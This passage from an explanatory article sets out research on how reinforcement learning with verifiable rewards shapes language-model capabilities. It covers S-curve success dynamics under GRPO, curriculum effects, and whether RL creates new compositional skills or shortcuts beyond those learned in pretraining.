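All-or-nothing reward can make learning look sudden even if nothing unusual happens inside the network. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives an equation for GRPO with a reward that is always accurate. Written in terms of the success rate q, it is

dq/dt = η q^1.5 (1 − q)^1.5

where η sets the speed of learning. As in the two-weight network, the result is an S-curve, here because there are few successes to reinforce when q is near zero. If η is 1, going from 0.01% to 1% takes about 180 units of time, while going from 1% to 90% takes only 25. A model that starts at 0.01% therefore spends 88% of the time before it reaches 90% below a success rate of 1%.

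This resembles the Manufactoria curve, but the equation describes the average success rate and does not include random variation. With 16 attempts per problem and a success rate of 0.01%, only about one group of attempts in 600 contains a success. Real training at such rates therefore depends heavily on chance and may make no progress.

The range of difficulty in the training problems also affects whether a skill appears gradually or suddenly. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved this in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* for a simplified transformer that already knows each single step and has to learn to chain the steps together. If the next hardest problems are only slightly longer, success on the easier ones soon makes them learnable, and progress is steady. If they are much longer, performance plateaus for a long time and then jumps. Huang and colleagues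 saw the same contrast when they trained language models on multiplication. Training mixtures that included every digit length gave steady progress, while those that skipped some lengths caused long delays or permanent plateaus.

### What counts as new

A model that fails a problem 128 times may still have some chance of solving it. With a 2.3% chance of success per attempt, it would fail all 128 about 5% of the time. Failures across many problems are stronger evidence. If all 12,800 attempts on 100 problems fail, the average success rate is unlikely to be above about 0.02%. But *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) points out that no finite number of attempts can distinguish a tiny probability from zero. Yue and colleagues add that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution.

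A capability can therefore be called new only relative to a realistic number of attempts. The Manufactoria skill was new by that standard, since the starting model showed no sign of it in 128 attempts and the trained model succeeded almost every time.

A capability that appears new may still be built from skills the pretrained model already had. As with exact-match scoring, the chances of getting each step right multiply. In a 20-step solution, raising the success rate per step from 60% to 95% raises the chance of a full solution from about one in 27,000 to 36%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning produces new abilities in this way. Sceptics could use the same calculation to argue that training only made existing steps more reliable.

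Better reliability is a weaker explanation when a model learns to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model what individual functions do to a string of letters. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions then taught it to apply unseen combinations, including chains of more than two functions. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not teach it to do this. In a post about the study, Yuan and colleagues argue that the results suggesting reinforcement learning adds no new capabilities hold only for tasks on which the starting model already does well when given many attempts per problem (large k).

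*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports the opposite result for arithmetic on disguised numbers. The model could solve the individual parts of a problem, but reinforcement learning did not teach it to chain them. When its earlier training included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts.

Qu offers a plausible way to reconcile such findings by asking separately whether a model can carry out each part of a task and whether it ever produces a complete solution. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some checkpoints carried out every part reliably but did not improve, because no complete solution came up during training. A modest amount of training on worked combinations fixed this. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar contrast for chains of four string functions. Models trained directly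 with reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy, while those first trained to combine functions improved from about 40% to 50% on one set of problems and from 48% to 61% on another.

The clearest attempt to separate the skills a model already had from those it gained in reinforcement learning also controls the pre-training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of letters, one rule at a time. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens.

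At the two highest difficulty levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, they could check every step. The model first got better at applying single rules, then began to merge them into valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step. It reused these shortcuts on later problems, though they were not among the steps in its pretraining data.

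Finetuning the pretrained model on its own successful attempts worked less well than GRPO. It also produced shortcuts, but many were invalid. A successful attempt can contain a bad step, and finetuning trains the model to repeat that step along with the rest. GRPO also compares successes with failures, so it can discourage steps that are more common in failures.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar behaviour in Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. The model used one type of shortcut correctly on seven of nine circuits, although no demonstration had included that shortcut and no training problem had required it. In both experiments, however, the token limit made the problems hard. The starting models might have solved more of them with room to write out every step, so the models learned a shorter method in training but may already have been able to find the answers.

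The shortcuts also depended on pre-training. In the letter task, they appeared sooner and more often when the pre-training data contained many shortening steps in a row. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the share of shortening steps about the same but made them follow one another less often, reinforcement learning produced far fewer shortcuts.
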